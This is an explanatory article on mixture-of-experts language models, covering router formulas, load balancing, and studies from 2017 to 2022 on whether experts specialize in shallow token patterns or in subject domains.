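# What experts in sparse language models specialize in: shallow lexical and syntactic patterns, and why they arise

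## How a mixture-of-experts layer routes text, and what it means for an expert to specialize

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text and has far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses at once. Each of its MoE layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small function, called the router, that selects only a few of them to run on each piece of text. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, trace the idea to the early 1990s, when each expert was a complete network. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it a building block for large language models, and Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call it the dominant choice for scaling them.

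Since 2021, researchers have often found experts that process numbers, possessives or punctuation marks, rather than subjects such as medicine, law or computer code, as the name "expert" suggests. How much this finding means depends on what the router bases its choice on, how often it chooses, and what "specialize" can mean for a component of this kind.

### The layer and its formula

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, this list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024).

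Each layer changes the hidden state twice. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, so that the state for "bank" comes to differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. A feed-forward network then works on each hidden state separately: it expands the list into a longer one of intermediate values, the neurons (14,336 of them in a Mixtral expert), and compresses the result back to the original length. Both steps add to the hidden state and neither overwrites it. In the notation of Herbst and colleagues, the state *r* after layer *l* is

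$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream.

An MoE layer alters only the last term. In place of one feed-forward network it has *N* of them, usually alike in design but with separate parameters, and these are the experts. The router stores one vector *w* for each expert. It multiplies the entries of that vector with the matching entries of the hidden state *x* and adds up the products, which gives the expert a score *s*. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights *g* that sum to one. The layer then runs the *k* experts with the highest weights (hence "top-*k* routing") and returns the weighted sum of their outputs:

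$$y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i=w_i\cdot x$$

Here *T* is the set of chosen experts and *E<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is what expert *i* computes from the hidden state.

Suppose a token's hidden state is (2, 1) and three experts have router vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their scores are 2, 1 and 3. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, which sum to roughly 30.19, so the softmax weights are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. With *k* = 2, the first and third experts run and the second does not. If the same token appears in another sentence, where attention has moved its hidden state to (1, 2), the scores become 1, 2 and 3. The third expert still runs, but the second replaces the first.

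Models differ in how they compute the weights of the chosen experts, though this doesn't change which experts run. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues present in *OLMoE* (2024), uses the formula unchanged, so the toy layer's weights would be 0.67 and 0.24, which add up to 0.91. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the chosen scores, which would give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. According to *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026), the reason for the second method is that when the router spreads its weights thinly over all experts, the chosen few carry little of the total and the layer's output shrinks.

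The router learns where to send tokens without being given correct assignments. Training adjusts the router and experts together to improve the model's text prediction, and the correction reaches the router because the weights it assigns multiply the experts' outputs. Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without intervention, the router tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts then get more training, which improves them and raises their scores further, while the rest learn very little. Uneven routing can also slow the model, since large models keep their experts on separate chips and one overloaded expert can hold up a whole layer. Designers therefore balance the load, either by penalizing uneven traffic during training or by using an assignment rule that gives every expert an equal number of tokens. As ElKady and colleagues note, this sends some tokens to an expert that is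 not their best match. Any account of what experts specialize in has to consider load balancing, because it determines part of the routing.

### A new choice for every token in every layer

Each MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, and routing starts afresh for every token in every such layer. Expert 3 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 3 in the next. Suppose someone puts a question of 40 tokens about a drug's side effects to Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts per layer. Reading the question takes 40 × 32 × 2 = 2,560 expert runs, and nothing in the design keeps the 40 tokens together. At no point does the model hand the question as a whole to a medical specialist. (Other designs come closer to that. Fedus and colleagues describe one called DEMix, whose builders assign experts to domains such as law and medicine explicitly.)

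The numbers are larger in more recent models. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 MoE layers of 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in total. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) searches among them for the experts responsible for individual facts.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) shows how a model whose router scores experts by the angle between vectors handled one sentence: "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." In the first layer, "film" went almost entirely to an expert whose usual tokens are film and movie words. "Released" went to an expert that also takes "recorded" and "built", "December" went to one for the names of months, and "was" and "received" went to the same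 two experts. The sentence's eleven words, all about one subject, went to at least eight experts in that layer.

In the first layer, the hidden state is still close to the bare token, but context can affect routing more in later layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) followed 500 instances of the colon through a model and found that they took different routes according to their grammatical role. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), which builds on that result, lists the roles: marking a data type in Python code, introducing a list, and separating hours from minutes. Both papers call the sequence of experts that a token visits from layer to layer its path. The steps of a path are not independent, since *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a correlation of 62% between the routing of consecutive layers even when each layer has its own router.

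### Why experts looked like readable units

Language models are hard to interpret partly because they compute an enormous number of values with no obvious meaning. Mixtral's experts alone produce a little over 917,000 neuron values for each token (32 layers × 2 experts × 14,336 neurons), and more than 900 million for a text of a thousand tokens. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so examining them one at a time gives unclear results.

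The router, by contrast, records 64 small integers per token, two for each of the 32 layers. Fedus and colleagues write that one can "read off a small discrete set of integers" instead of interpreting possibly trillions of numbers. Anyone with access to the model can log those integers, sort the tokens by expert and look through the lists, without training a second model.

Another argument for specialization was that an MoE model does well while using only a small part of its parameters on each token, so that part presumably suits the token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this the specialization hypothesis and describes how naturally it leads people to expect one expert for medical text and another for storytelling. But the hypothesis does not imply this division by subject. A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, and written language has far more topics, constructions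 and patterns of reasoning than that, so every expert must serve many of them. Only measurement can show whether related ones end up in the same expert.

Some researchers still hope to find experts that specialize by subject. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a language model labelled each of the 128 experts in one layer, and several of the labels read like subjects, such as "HTML CSS and JavaScript frontend development" and "Java and Android programming". Another label, "source code syntax and declarations", is closer to grammar. The language model wrote each label from a word cloud for that expert, so the label describes the expert but does not by itself establish what the expert contributes to the mixture-of-experts model's output.

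### Shallow and domain specialization

An expert shows shallow specialization when the tokens it receives share a surface property, such as spelling, word identity or part of speech. For example, Fedus and colleagues use the word "shallow" to describe an expert that receives the articles "a" and "the". The extreme form is context-independent routing, in which a token goes to the same expert whatever text surrounds it. The colons above show that not all routing is context-independent.

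An expert specializes in a domain when its tokens come from texts on one subject or of one kind, such as medicine or code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the first layer of OLMoE, which routes each token to eight experts, included the same expert for nearly every token of scientific papers from arXiv.

Their work also measures both kinds of specialization. Domain specialization is the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert. Vocabulary specialization, which measures the shallow kind, is the share of one vocabulary item's occurrences that reach the expert. OLMoE routes each token to 8 of 64 experts, so random routing would give 12.5% on either measure when all eight chosen experts are counted.

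A high value means that much of the domain's text goes to the expert, but it does not measure what else the expert receives. ArXiv papers supplied about 21 billion of OLMoE's roughly 4,060 billion tokens of training data, or half a percent. If the expert that receives nearly all arXiv tokens carried an even load, it processed 12.5% of all tokens, and arXiv text made up only about 4% of its intake during training. Calling it "the arXiv expert" would then be badly misleading, even though nearly all arXiv tokens pass through it.

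The two kinds of specialization also overlap, because vocabulary varies by subject. One OLMoE expert in layer 7 receives family terms such as "daughter" and "husband", and is also among the most active in its layer on text from books. Muennighoff and colleagues connect the two observations, because novels and memoirs mention daughters more often than scientific papers do. A count by domain would show a preference for books, but a preference for a few dozen words might explain it. Distinguishing the two requires holding the word fixed while varying the text around it, or holding the subject fixed while varying the words, which a simple tally doesn't do.

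### What an expert receives, what it computes, what the model loses without it

Discussions of specialization often conflate three questions: which tokens an expert receives, what it computes on them, and what the model loses when the expert is removed.

Which tokens an expert receives is the easiest aspect of specialization to measure, since it requires only the router's expert assignments, and many studies measure nothing else. Fedus and colleagues warn that a list of tokens leaves out the context contained in the hidden states the expert works on. The hidden state at a comma may carry information about the clause before it, so an expert whose list consists of commas could be processing the clause.

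Identifying what an expert computes requires examining its output. Herbst and colleagues point out that when the router selects an expert, the expert only gets the opportunity to process a token and may still return a vector close to zero. They therefore look at what each expert adds to the residual stream. Their descriptions include "closing brackets in LaTeX", which is much narrower than a domain but more informative than a list of brackets.

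To find out what a model loses without an expert, one has to remove that expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) did this for OLMoE and two other open models in *From Observation to Intervention*. They tested four statistics of the sort that engineers use to decide which experts a model can do without, including how often an expert runs and its average routing weight. At 200 token positions for each combination of statistic, layer and model, they switched off the active expert that ranked highest, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage to next-token prediction. The statistic did not reliably predict the damage in any of the 60 combinations. They acknowledge that samples of this size could have missed small effects.

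Another of their experiments suggests why. They switched off up to seven of the eight active experts in six of OLMoE's layers, one layer at a time, starting with the highest-weighted experts. In the tested layers from the first to the tenth, the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, a drop of about 8% in the probability the model gives to the correct next token. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, a drop of about 35%. So an expert in an early layer can have a clean list of tokens even though the model does almost as well without it at that position. These results are averages over ordinary encyclopedia text, so some experts may still matter a great deal for rare tokens.

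The opposite intervention is to force an expert into use. Athmaram and colleagues raised the router's scores for chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without changing the hidden state. When they routed a colon from Python code along the path of a clock-time colon, the share of digits in the model's continuation rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. The effect was weaker for subject matter. A path built from Chinese words for religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but the model's generated text hardly changed. The method also exaggerates an expert's normal role, since it raises the expert's weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. The religion experts still had an effect at that natural weight, but not at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

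## The first inspections, 2017 to 2021: translation experts, BASE layers and hash layers

### Three experts in a translation model

The practice of describing an expert by the words it receives goes back at least to an appendix table in a paper by Shazeer and colleagues, who trained a model to translate English into French. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had an MoE layer with 2,048 experts and used four of them for each token. The layers around it were recurrent, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward.

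For three of the 2,048 experts, Shazeer and colleagues sorted the tokens of one training batch by the weight the router gave that expert, and printed the top ten with their neighbouring words. The ten for expert 381 are mostly forms of "innovation" and "researcher". Expert 2004 has words about speed and change, such as "rapid", "quick" and "volatile". For expert 752, all ten are the article "a", in phrases such as "plays a critical", "taken a leading" and "have a central". They describe it as the "a" that introduces the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership. Eight of the ten fit that description, but "provides a legislative" and "established a reconciliation" don't.

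They concluded that the experts had become "highly specialized by syntax and/or semantics". Three experts are limited evidence for that conclusion, and ranking by weight selects each expert's clearest cases. A batch held roughly 16,000 words for each of 64 processors, counting both languages, so an average expert received something like a thousand English tokens per batch, of which the table shows ten.

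Still, the word "a" alone does not explain expert 752's list. Most occurrences of "a" in English have nothing to do with leadership, and those must have gone to other experts or received lower weights. When Fedus and colleagues summarized the table five years later, they left out this context and described the expert simply as one that processed the article "a".

### BASE layers: an equal share for every expert

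The best-known early inspection appeared in *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021), a paper written mainly to eliminate the balancing penalty. Engineers have to tune that penalty, and it still doesn't guarantee an even load. The paper replaces it with balanced assignment of sparse experts (BASE), in which an algorithm gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens during training.

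The main BASE model had 24 ordinary transformer layers (attention plus feed-forward network) and one BASE layer in the middle, whose 128 experts were spread across 128 processors. Each token went to one expert. The model had 44 billion parameters, about 1.3 billion of them shared by all tokens.

An expert's score for a token is the usual product of its router vector *w<sub>e</sub>* and the hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>*, but the scores turn into a choice in a different way. With *T* tokens and *E* experts, the algorithm looks for the assignment *a* that makes the total score as high as possible while filling every expert's quota exactly:

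$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\cdot w_{a_t}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \#\{t: a_t=e\}=\frac{T}{E}\ \text{ for every } e$$

Mathematicians know this as a linear assignment problem, the same one a manager faces when matching workers to jobs.

Suppose a batch has four tokens and two experts, A and B, and each expert must take two tokens. "Two" scores 5 with A and 1 with B, "80" scores 6 and 1, "50" scores 4 and 3, and "his" scores 1 and 4. If every token went to its best expert, A would get all three numbers, for a total score of 19. The quota forces one of them to move to B. Moving "50" lowers the total by only one point, to 18, while moving "Two" or "80" would lower it by four or five. So "50" joins "his" at B because of the other tokens in the batch, and with fewer numbers among them it would have gone to A.

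Solving this for all the tokens on 128 processors at once would take too long, so each processor solves it for its own 2,048 tokens, which come from two passages of 1,024 tokens each. This makes it harder for experts to specialize, because each processor has to give every expert 2,048 / 128 = 16 tokens. An expert that was starting to specialize in medicine would get 16 tokens from a processor with two football reports, and only 16 from a processor with two medical articles.

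Lewis and colleagues recognized that the tokens in a passage usually belong to the same domain and that this might keep experts from specializing in domains. They therefore added a random shuffle before the assignment. Each processor sends an equal share of its tokens to every other processor, so each one balances a mixture drawn from the whole batch. The would-be medical expert can then fill its 16 places with medical tokens if the mixture contains enough of them.

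This makes their later finding more informative. If they had balanced each passage separately, the quota alone could have explained an absence of subject experts. The experts still have equal quotas across the whole mixture, so a subject that makes up 5% of the training text would fill more than six of the 128 experts, and one that makes up 0.1% would fill only an eighth of one.

When the trained model is in use, there are no quotas, and each token goes to its highest-scoring expert. Quotas could let the model use information from the text it is supposed to predict. In the example above, the expert for "50" depends on which other tokens are present, and some of those may come later in the text. On held-out text, the load stayed reasonably even without quotas. It was less even than the load from tokens' first choices in models trained with a balancing penalty, but more even than the load from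 second choices in a model that used two experts per token.

### How the gate lets an expert specialize

The assignment algorithm only reads the scores. Something else has to teach the router vectors which tokens an expert is good at, and in a BASE layer this is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the expert's output *f*(*h*) before the layer adds it to the hidden state:

$$h_t' = h_t+\sigma(h_t\cdot w_{a_t})\,f_{a_t}(h_t),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

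The sigmoid function σ turns a score of 2 into a gate of about 0.88, a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of −2 into about 0.12. An expert that has to take a poorly matching token to fill its quota therefore changes that token only a little.

To see how this leads to specialization, let *g* be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the layer's output, that is, the direction in which a change to the output would raise the loss fastest. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the router vector of the chosen expert:

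$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sigma(z)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr)\,\bigl(g\cdot f(h)\bigr)\,h,\qquad z=h\cdot w$$

If the expert's output helps with this token, it points against *g*, so *g* · *f*(*h*) is negative. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so it adds a small positive multiple of *h* to *w*. This raises the expert's score for this hidden state and similar ones. If the output makes the prediction worse, training subtracts a multiple of *h* and the score goes down.

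Over many steps, *w* accumulates the hidden states on which the expert was useful. An expert that happens to do slightly better on possessives early in training gets higher scores for them and so receives more of them, which gives it more chances to improve.

The sigmoid also lets the router learn from the expert's weight when each token uses only one expert. A softmax over the chosen scores alone, which Mixtral uses for its two experts, would always give a single expert a weight of 1, so the router would get no gradient from it. The sigmoid depends on the chosen expert's own score, and experts are compared only during assignment.

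In this mechanism, the router vector moves toward whatever the useful hidden states have in common. That could in principle be a subject such as medicine as easily as a grammatical pattern such as possessives.

### What Lewis and colleagues found

The inspection takes up two short paragraphs and one table of their paper. From reading sample passages, Lewis and colleagues concluded that many assignments seemed to depend on "very local syntactic information", and that the token the model was reading was often highly indicative of the expert. They then listed 21 of the 128 experts with the five tokens that occurred most often when the model chose that expert. Eight of the rows are enough to give the flavour:

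| Expert | Five most frequent tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 | year, years, billion, million, tonnes |
| 42 | two, 50, 1, 80, 000 |
| 101 | B, T, W, H, k |
| 125 | his, 's, its, their, our |
| 126 | said, says, means, noting, out |
| 23 | funding, budget, benefits, pressure, price |
| 98 | waiver, procedures, warrant, status, loans |
| 105 | app, Windows, Microsoft, board, 10 |

The table lists quantities for expert 5, numbers for expert 42, word fragments for expert 101 and possessives for expert 125. Other rows list forms of "be" ("is", "was", "be", "been", "were") or words related to motion ("going", "go", "come", "back", "return").

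The table lists the tokens that the experts process, as the lists for later models do. Lewis and colleagues call these the most frequent "previous" words because they count from the word the model is about to predict. The term could easily be misread to mean that the router looked at the word before the one it was routing. After "the bank raised its", the router works on the hidden state at "its", and the model has to predict something like "rates", so "its" is the previous word only in relation to "rates".

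Their BASE layer sat halfway up the model, after 12 rounds of attention, so the hidden state at "its" could already contain a good deal about the bank and its rates. A preference for single words would be unsurprising in the first layer, but here the router could have routed tokens by context instead.

### How much the table can support

Lewis and colleagues chose which 21 experts to show, and these make up 16% of the layer. They note in the caption that for "many other experts" the choice depends on longer context and is harder to visualize. Later citations tend to omit this limit on the finding. Fedus and colleagues, for instance, reprint eight of the 21 rows without the remark. They also list punctuation and visual descriptions among the specialities in their caption, though neither appears in those eight rows.

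The table has no percentages either. The five tokens listed for expert 125 might make up 90% of what it receives or 10%, and half of all possessives might go to other experts. The claim that a token is "highly indicative" of its expert is about where that token's occurrences go, and it is based on the sample passages, without a measured rate.

Is the pattern real at all, then? I think the rows themselves settle that much, even without a baseline. *Under random routing, every expert would receive the same mix of tokens, and every row would start with the commonest ones in English: "the", "of", "and", the comma.*

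None of those four appears in any of the 21 rows, so word identity strongly influenced which tokens these experts received.

Their absence also suggests where context may have mattered. Each expert's quota was 1/128 of the tokens, or about 0.8%. If "the" makes up 4% of a text, it fills the quotas of five experts and part of a sixth. During training, then, something other than the word itself had to determine which expert received each "the". Some of the experts that Lewis and colleagues found hard to visualize may have shared these very common tokens.

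Even the published rows suggest that context affected routing. Expert 105 has "10" alongside "Windows" and "Microsoft", although expert 42 handles numbers. The most likely reason is the product name Windows 10, which would mean the router took the previous word into account. "Out" is listed with "said" and "noting", probably because it often came from "pointed out". These are guesses from five-word lists, but they count against the idea that each word had one fixed expert.

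Experts 23, 98 and 105 in the table could also be read as subject experts, in finance, law and computing respectively. Lewis and colleagues classify all three more cautiously, as clusters of related nouns. The table doesn't show whether expert 105 also receives "the" and "is" in texts about software, which would help show which reading is right.

They gave a possible reason for the groupings, which is that tokens in the same row may tend to have similar next words. They also suggested that simpler routing methods might do just as well, since the signals were "fairly superficial".

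### Hash layers: routing by a fixed table

Three months later, researchers at the same company tried about the simplest method there is. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, removed the router altogether. Before training, they drew up a table that gives every token in the vocabulary one expert, and they never changed it. If the table sends "its" to expert 17, every "its" in every text goes to expert 17. This is context-independent routing by construction. (The name comes from hash functions, which computer scientists use to sort items into a fixed number of buckets.)

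Only the choice of expert ignores context. The expert itself still works on the full hidden state:

$$h_t'=\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(h_t)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token and *h<sub>t</sub>* is its hidden state, so expert 17 can process an "its" that refers to a bank differently from an "its" that refers to a cat. The method needs no balancing penalty or assignment algorithm. It also fixes which tokens each expert receives from the start, whereas a learned router keeps changing them during training.

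Most of the experiments used a model with 11 decoder layers, trained to write replies in Reddit discussions. Roller and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network in the seventh layer with 64 experts. The vocabulary had 8,008 tokens, or about 125 per expert. They mainly compared this model with the Switch Transformer, a Google design of the same year in which a learned router uses the hidden state to pick one expert, with a penalty for uneven load.

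They then varied the rule for choosing the expert and kept the rest of the model the same. The results are in perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A perplexity of 24 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.

| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing: ordinary model without experts | 24.90 |
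| Current token, table balanced by frequency | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread over different experts | 23.17 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, learned router | 23.43 |
| Hidden state, learned router (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Current token, similar tokens grouped in one expert | 23.90 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Previous and current token together | 24.19 |
| Another model's guess at the next token | 25.02 |
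| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The balanced table assigns tokens to experts in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent and giving each to the expert with the lightest load so far. It improves on the ordinary model by 1.74 points, against 1.25 for the learned Switch router. Even a purely random table beats Switch. The model in the bottom row routes tokens by position and does no better with its 64 experts than without them, so the additional parameters help only if the routing rule is informative.

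### Where the fixed table wins and where it loses

With 16 experts in the layer, the two methods are about equal, at 24.01 for the table and 24.00 for Switch (lower is better). The table does better with 32 experts, and with 128 it scores 22.89 to Switch's 23.52. On a second, more general collection of English text, the table scores 26.99 to Switch's 27.41 with 64 experts. Roller and colleagues suggest that choosing a good division matters most when there are few experts, and that many different divisions work well enough when there are many.

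Switch beats the fixed tables in two settings. The first is a model with five MoE layers of 16 experts each, where Switch reaches 23.00 and the tables 23.21. That lead depends on the strength of the balancing penalty, since a weaker one brings Switch to 23.19, almost level with the tables. The second is a collection of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of almost 268,000 words, where Switch reaches 31.76 and the table 32.32. When the researchers split the same articles into tokens from the 8,008-token vocabulary, the table did better, with 11.58 against 11.67 for Switch. A fixed table evidently works better when each entry is frequent enough to learn from.

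Roller and colleagues compared hash layers with BASE by using the BASE code, data and training settings and changing only the routing. Both models had 4.5 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the model in the original inspection. The hash layer had lower perplexity throughout training and completed about 11% more updates per second because it needed no shuffle. They show the perplexities as two curves and give no final figures in the text. They also report that the BASE model became mildly unstable late in training, presumably because its assignments kept shifting, so part of the perplexity gap may reflect a training problem rather than the quality of the routing.

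These differences are all modest. The gap between 23.65 and 23.16 is about 2%, and the paper gives only one figure for each setting, without indicating how much repeated runs would vary. It is therefore safer to conclude that the fixed table was competitive than to read much into third or fourth place in the ranking.

### Why grouping similar tokens did worse

For the row on grouping, Roller and colleagues built a table by clustering the token vectors of an already trained model, so that tokens with similar vectors shared an expert. This produces roughly the kind of experts that Lewis and colleagues had found, such as one for possessives and another for numbers. Perplexity with this table was 23.90, clearly worse than the 23.22 with the random table.

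Their explanation is that experts are most useful for fine distinctions. "His" and "its" behave almost alike, so a model needs extra capacity to tell them apart, and sending them to different experts provides more of it. To test this, they kept the same clusters but spread each cluster's members evenly over all 64 experts, and perplexity went back to 23.17.

That fits the explanation without confirming it, and Roller and colleagues call the evidence partial. The deliberate spread had little room to improve on the random table, which already separates similar tokens almost completely, since any two tokens have only a 1-in-64 chance of sharing an expert. Its small lead of 0.05 therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from separating similar tokens. Uneven load could also have affected the results, because a cluster of very common words would give one expert far more work than the others. The paper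 shows the loads only for the random and balanced tables.

In two further experiments, models also did better when tokens had more distinctive sets of parameters. The first used a model with five MoE layers of 16 experts, and compared having the same table in every layer with having a different one in each. With a single table, about 500 tokens share each set of experts. With five different tables there are 16<sup>5</sup>, or just over a million, possible combinations, and nearly every token has one to itself. Switching to five tables lowered perplexity from 23.74 to 23.21. The second experiment split the experts of a single layer into segments and chose each segment with a separate table. With 32 experts, going from one table to two, four and eight lowered perplexity from 23.58 to 23.48, 23.38 and 23.28, without changing the number of parameters.

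In these experiments, arbitrary lists of tokens helped more than organized ones, which casts doubt on the idea that the BASE experts' tidy lists of possessives and numbers help the model. Roller and colleagues note that learned routers apply a simple function to the hidden state, which tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, and that this may put them at a disadvantage. The groups would then be a by-product of how routers work, with no special value for the model.

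### Why more context did not help

Choosing by the previous token gave 24.16, and choosing by the previous and current tokens together gave 24.19, a full point worse than the current token alone. Roller and colleagues suggest that pairs did worse because the previous token is less relevant and because there are too many pairs. A vocabulary of 8,008 tokens allows about 64 million of them. The table spreads the occurrences of "its" over all 64 experts according to the previous word, whether or not the pairs have anything in common, so every expert has to learn "its" from a fraction of the examples.

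A table of random pairs is therefore a poor stand-in for a router that uses context well. Such a router could send "its" to one expert in "the bank raised its" and "the firm cut its", and to another in "the cat licked its". The experiment shows only that routing by hashed context performs badly.

The row for the learned router that receives only the current token is a better test. Roller and colleagues kept the Switch router but replaced its hidden-state input with a separate vector for each token. The router could still learn which tokens to group, but had no access to the surrounding text. Perplexity improved from 23.65 to 23.43 with 64 experts, and from 23.52 to 23.26 with 128. In this model, the context in the hidden state gave the Switch router no measurable benefit and may have made it slightly worse.

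Another experiment limits that conclusion. When Roller and colleagues had the table choose the expert by the *next* token, which the model was supposed to predict, perplexity dropped to 1.97. The comparison is unfair because the expert's identity gives away most of the answer, but it shows that the choice of expert can matter a great deal if it contains information the model lacks. When they used another model's guess at the next token instead, the benefit disappeared and perplexity was 25.02. Hidden states are also biased toward the model's own predictions, and Roller and colleagues suspected that this makes them a poor basis for routing.

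### What hash layers prove about learned routers

Hash layers show that a model can benefit from experts even when the rule that assigns tokens to them does not use context, grammar or meaning. A learned router's good performance is therefore not evidence that it relies on anything deeper than word identity.

Two models can reach the same perplexity with quite different routing, so the hash layer results don't show that learned routers are lookup tables. Roller and colleagues didn't record how often Switch or BASE sent the same word to different experts, and researchers measured this directly only in later, openly available models. The results also don't prove that a fixed table is the best possible router, and Roller and colleagues thought that perhaps "none of the current approaches are routing particularly well". They recommended further work on learned routing.

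A larger comparison soon supported that recommendation. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models at DeepMind, in six sizes and with up to 512 experts per layer. They compared hash routing with a variant of BASE and with a router trained by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to better predictions more likely. The BASE variant performed best at every model size, and hash routing generally performed worst. The benefit of experts shrank as the models grew, and it shrank faster with hashing. Clark and colleagues extrapolated from their fitted curves to estimate that hash routing would stop helping once the underlying model reached about 83 billion parameters, compared with 937 billion for the BASE variant, but they caution that both figures depend heavily on the amount of training text.

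The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues put experts in every other layer, while Roller and colleagues got most of their favourable results with a single MoE layer, and Switch was slightly ahead in their five-layer model too. The hash rules also differed. Clark and colleagues divided each token's ID by the number of experts and used the remainder, without balancing the table by token frequency. They warn in general that results from a single model size do not carry over to others, and this applies especially to the hash experiments.

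The BASE variant's better performance still doesn't show that context made the difference. A learned router can beat a fixed table by using the surrounding text, or just by dividing the vocabulary better. To separate these explanations, Clark and colleagues would have needed a learned router that sees only the current token, which was not among their three methods.

Fixed tables have since been used in a more limited way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models whose first several layers choose experts by a hash of the token. The previous generation had ordinary feed-forward networks in those layers. The remaining MoE layers still compute scores from the hidden state. A lookup table suits the early layers because the hidden state there is still close to the bare token.

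## Larger language models, 2021 to 2022: what GLaM and ST-MoE showed

### GLaM's design

GLaM (Generalist Language Model) was Google's attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3 at a lower running cost. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of models, the largest of which has 1.2 trillion parameters and uses 96.6 billion of them, about 8%, for each token.

Every other layer of GLaM is an MoE layer with 64 experts, and the router picks two of them for each token. Google's announcement of the model, *More Efficient In-Context Learning with GLaM* (Dai and Du, 2021), reports 32 MoE layers. That makes 2,048 experts in all, and each token passes through 64 of them.

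To keep the load even, Du and colleagues added a balancing penalty to the prediction loss, with a weight of 0.01:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{balance}}$$

The penalty is less strict than the quotas in BASE, because an expert can still take more than its share of tokens if the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty. If the load were perfectly even, each of GLaM's experts would receive 2/64 of the tokens, or about 3%.

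Dai and Du report that GLaM had a higher average score on 29 benchmarks than GPT-3, which uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. This is good evidence that experts make a model more efficient, but the experts could have divided the work in almost any way. Hash layers had already improved a model even though they assigned tokens to experts arbitrarily.

### Did GLaM find shallow experts?

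The August 2022 version of GLaM covers accuracy, training data quality, scaling, energy use and bias, but contains no analysis of which tokens each expert receives. It therefore provides no evidence that experts specialize in shallow patterns or in domains.

Google's announcement comes closest to a claim about specialization. Dai and Du write in it that the experts in an MoE model are "each specialized for different inputs", but they don't name any kind of input or list any tokens. The phrase is part of a general introduction to MoE models and would be equally true of a hash layer.

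Later papers by some of the same people don't treat GLaM as evidence on this point. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) shares four of its eight authors with GLaM, but it cites the translation experts of 2017 as earlier signs of specialization. Fedus and Zoph, who had both worked on GLaM, wrote the 2022 review with one other author. It discusses GLaM's efficiency and benchmark results but leaves it out of the section on interpretability. More recently, Herbst and colleagues cited two papers from 2024, not GLaM, for the view that experts mainly handle surface-level concepts.

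So, as far as these texts go, only that one general phrase supports citing GLaM for shallow experts. Anyone who cites it for this seems most likely to have confused it with *ST-MoE*, which came out two months later from an overlapping group at Google. The largest model in *ST-MoE* trained partly on GLaM's data, and the paper, unlike GLaM, lists tokens for individual experts.

### How Zoph and colleagues traced tokens

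ST-MoE stands for "Stable and Transferable Mixture-of-Experts". Most of the paper is about keeping training stable and adapting the trained model to specific tasks, and about three pages near the end cover the tracing of tokens. Zoph and colleagues traced tokens through ST-MoE-L, which has 4.1 billion parameters, rather than through the paper's main model, which has 269 billion. ST-MoE-L is less than a tenth of the size of the BASE model that Lewis and colleagues inspected.

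ST-MoE-L has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. It learned by filling gaps in text. For example, the encoder might receive "I went to ___ to buy ___", with a numbered marker in each gap, and the decoder would have to produce the first marker, "the store", the second marker and "milk". Zoph and colleagues call these markers sentinel tokens, though "mask tokens" is also common. In the encoder, attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at a word can contain information about the words before and after it.

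Each half has six MoE layers with 32 experts. Zoph and colleagues ran a batch of text through the trained model and inspected the assignments by hand, layer by layer.

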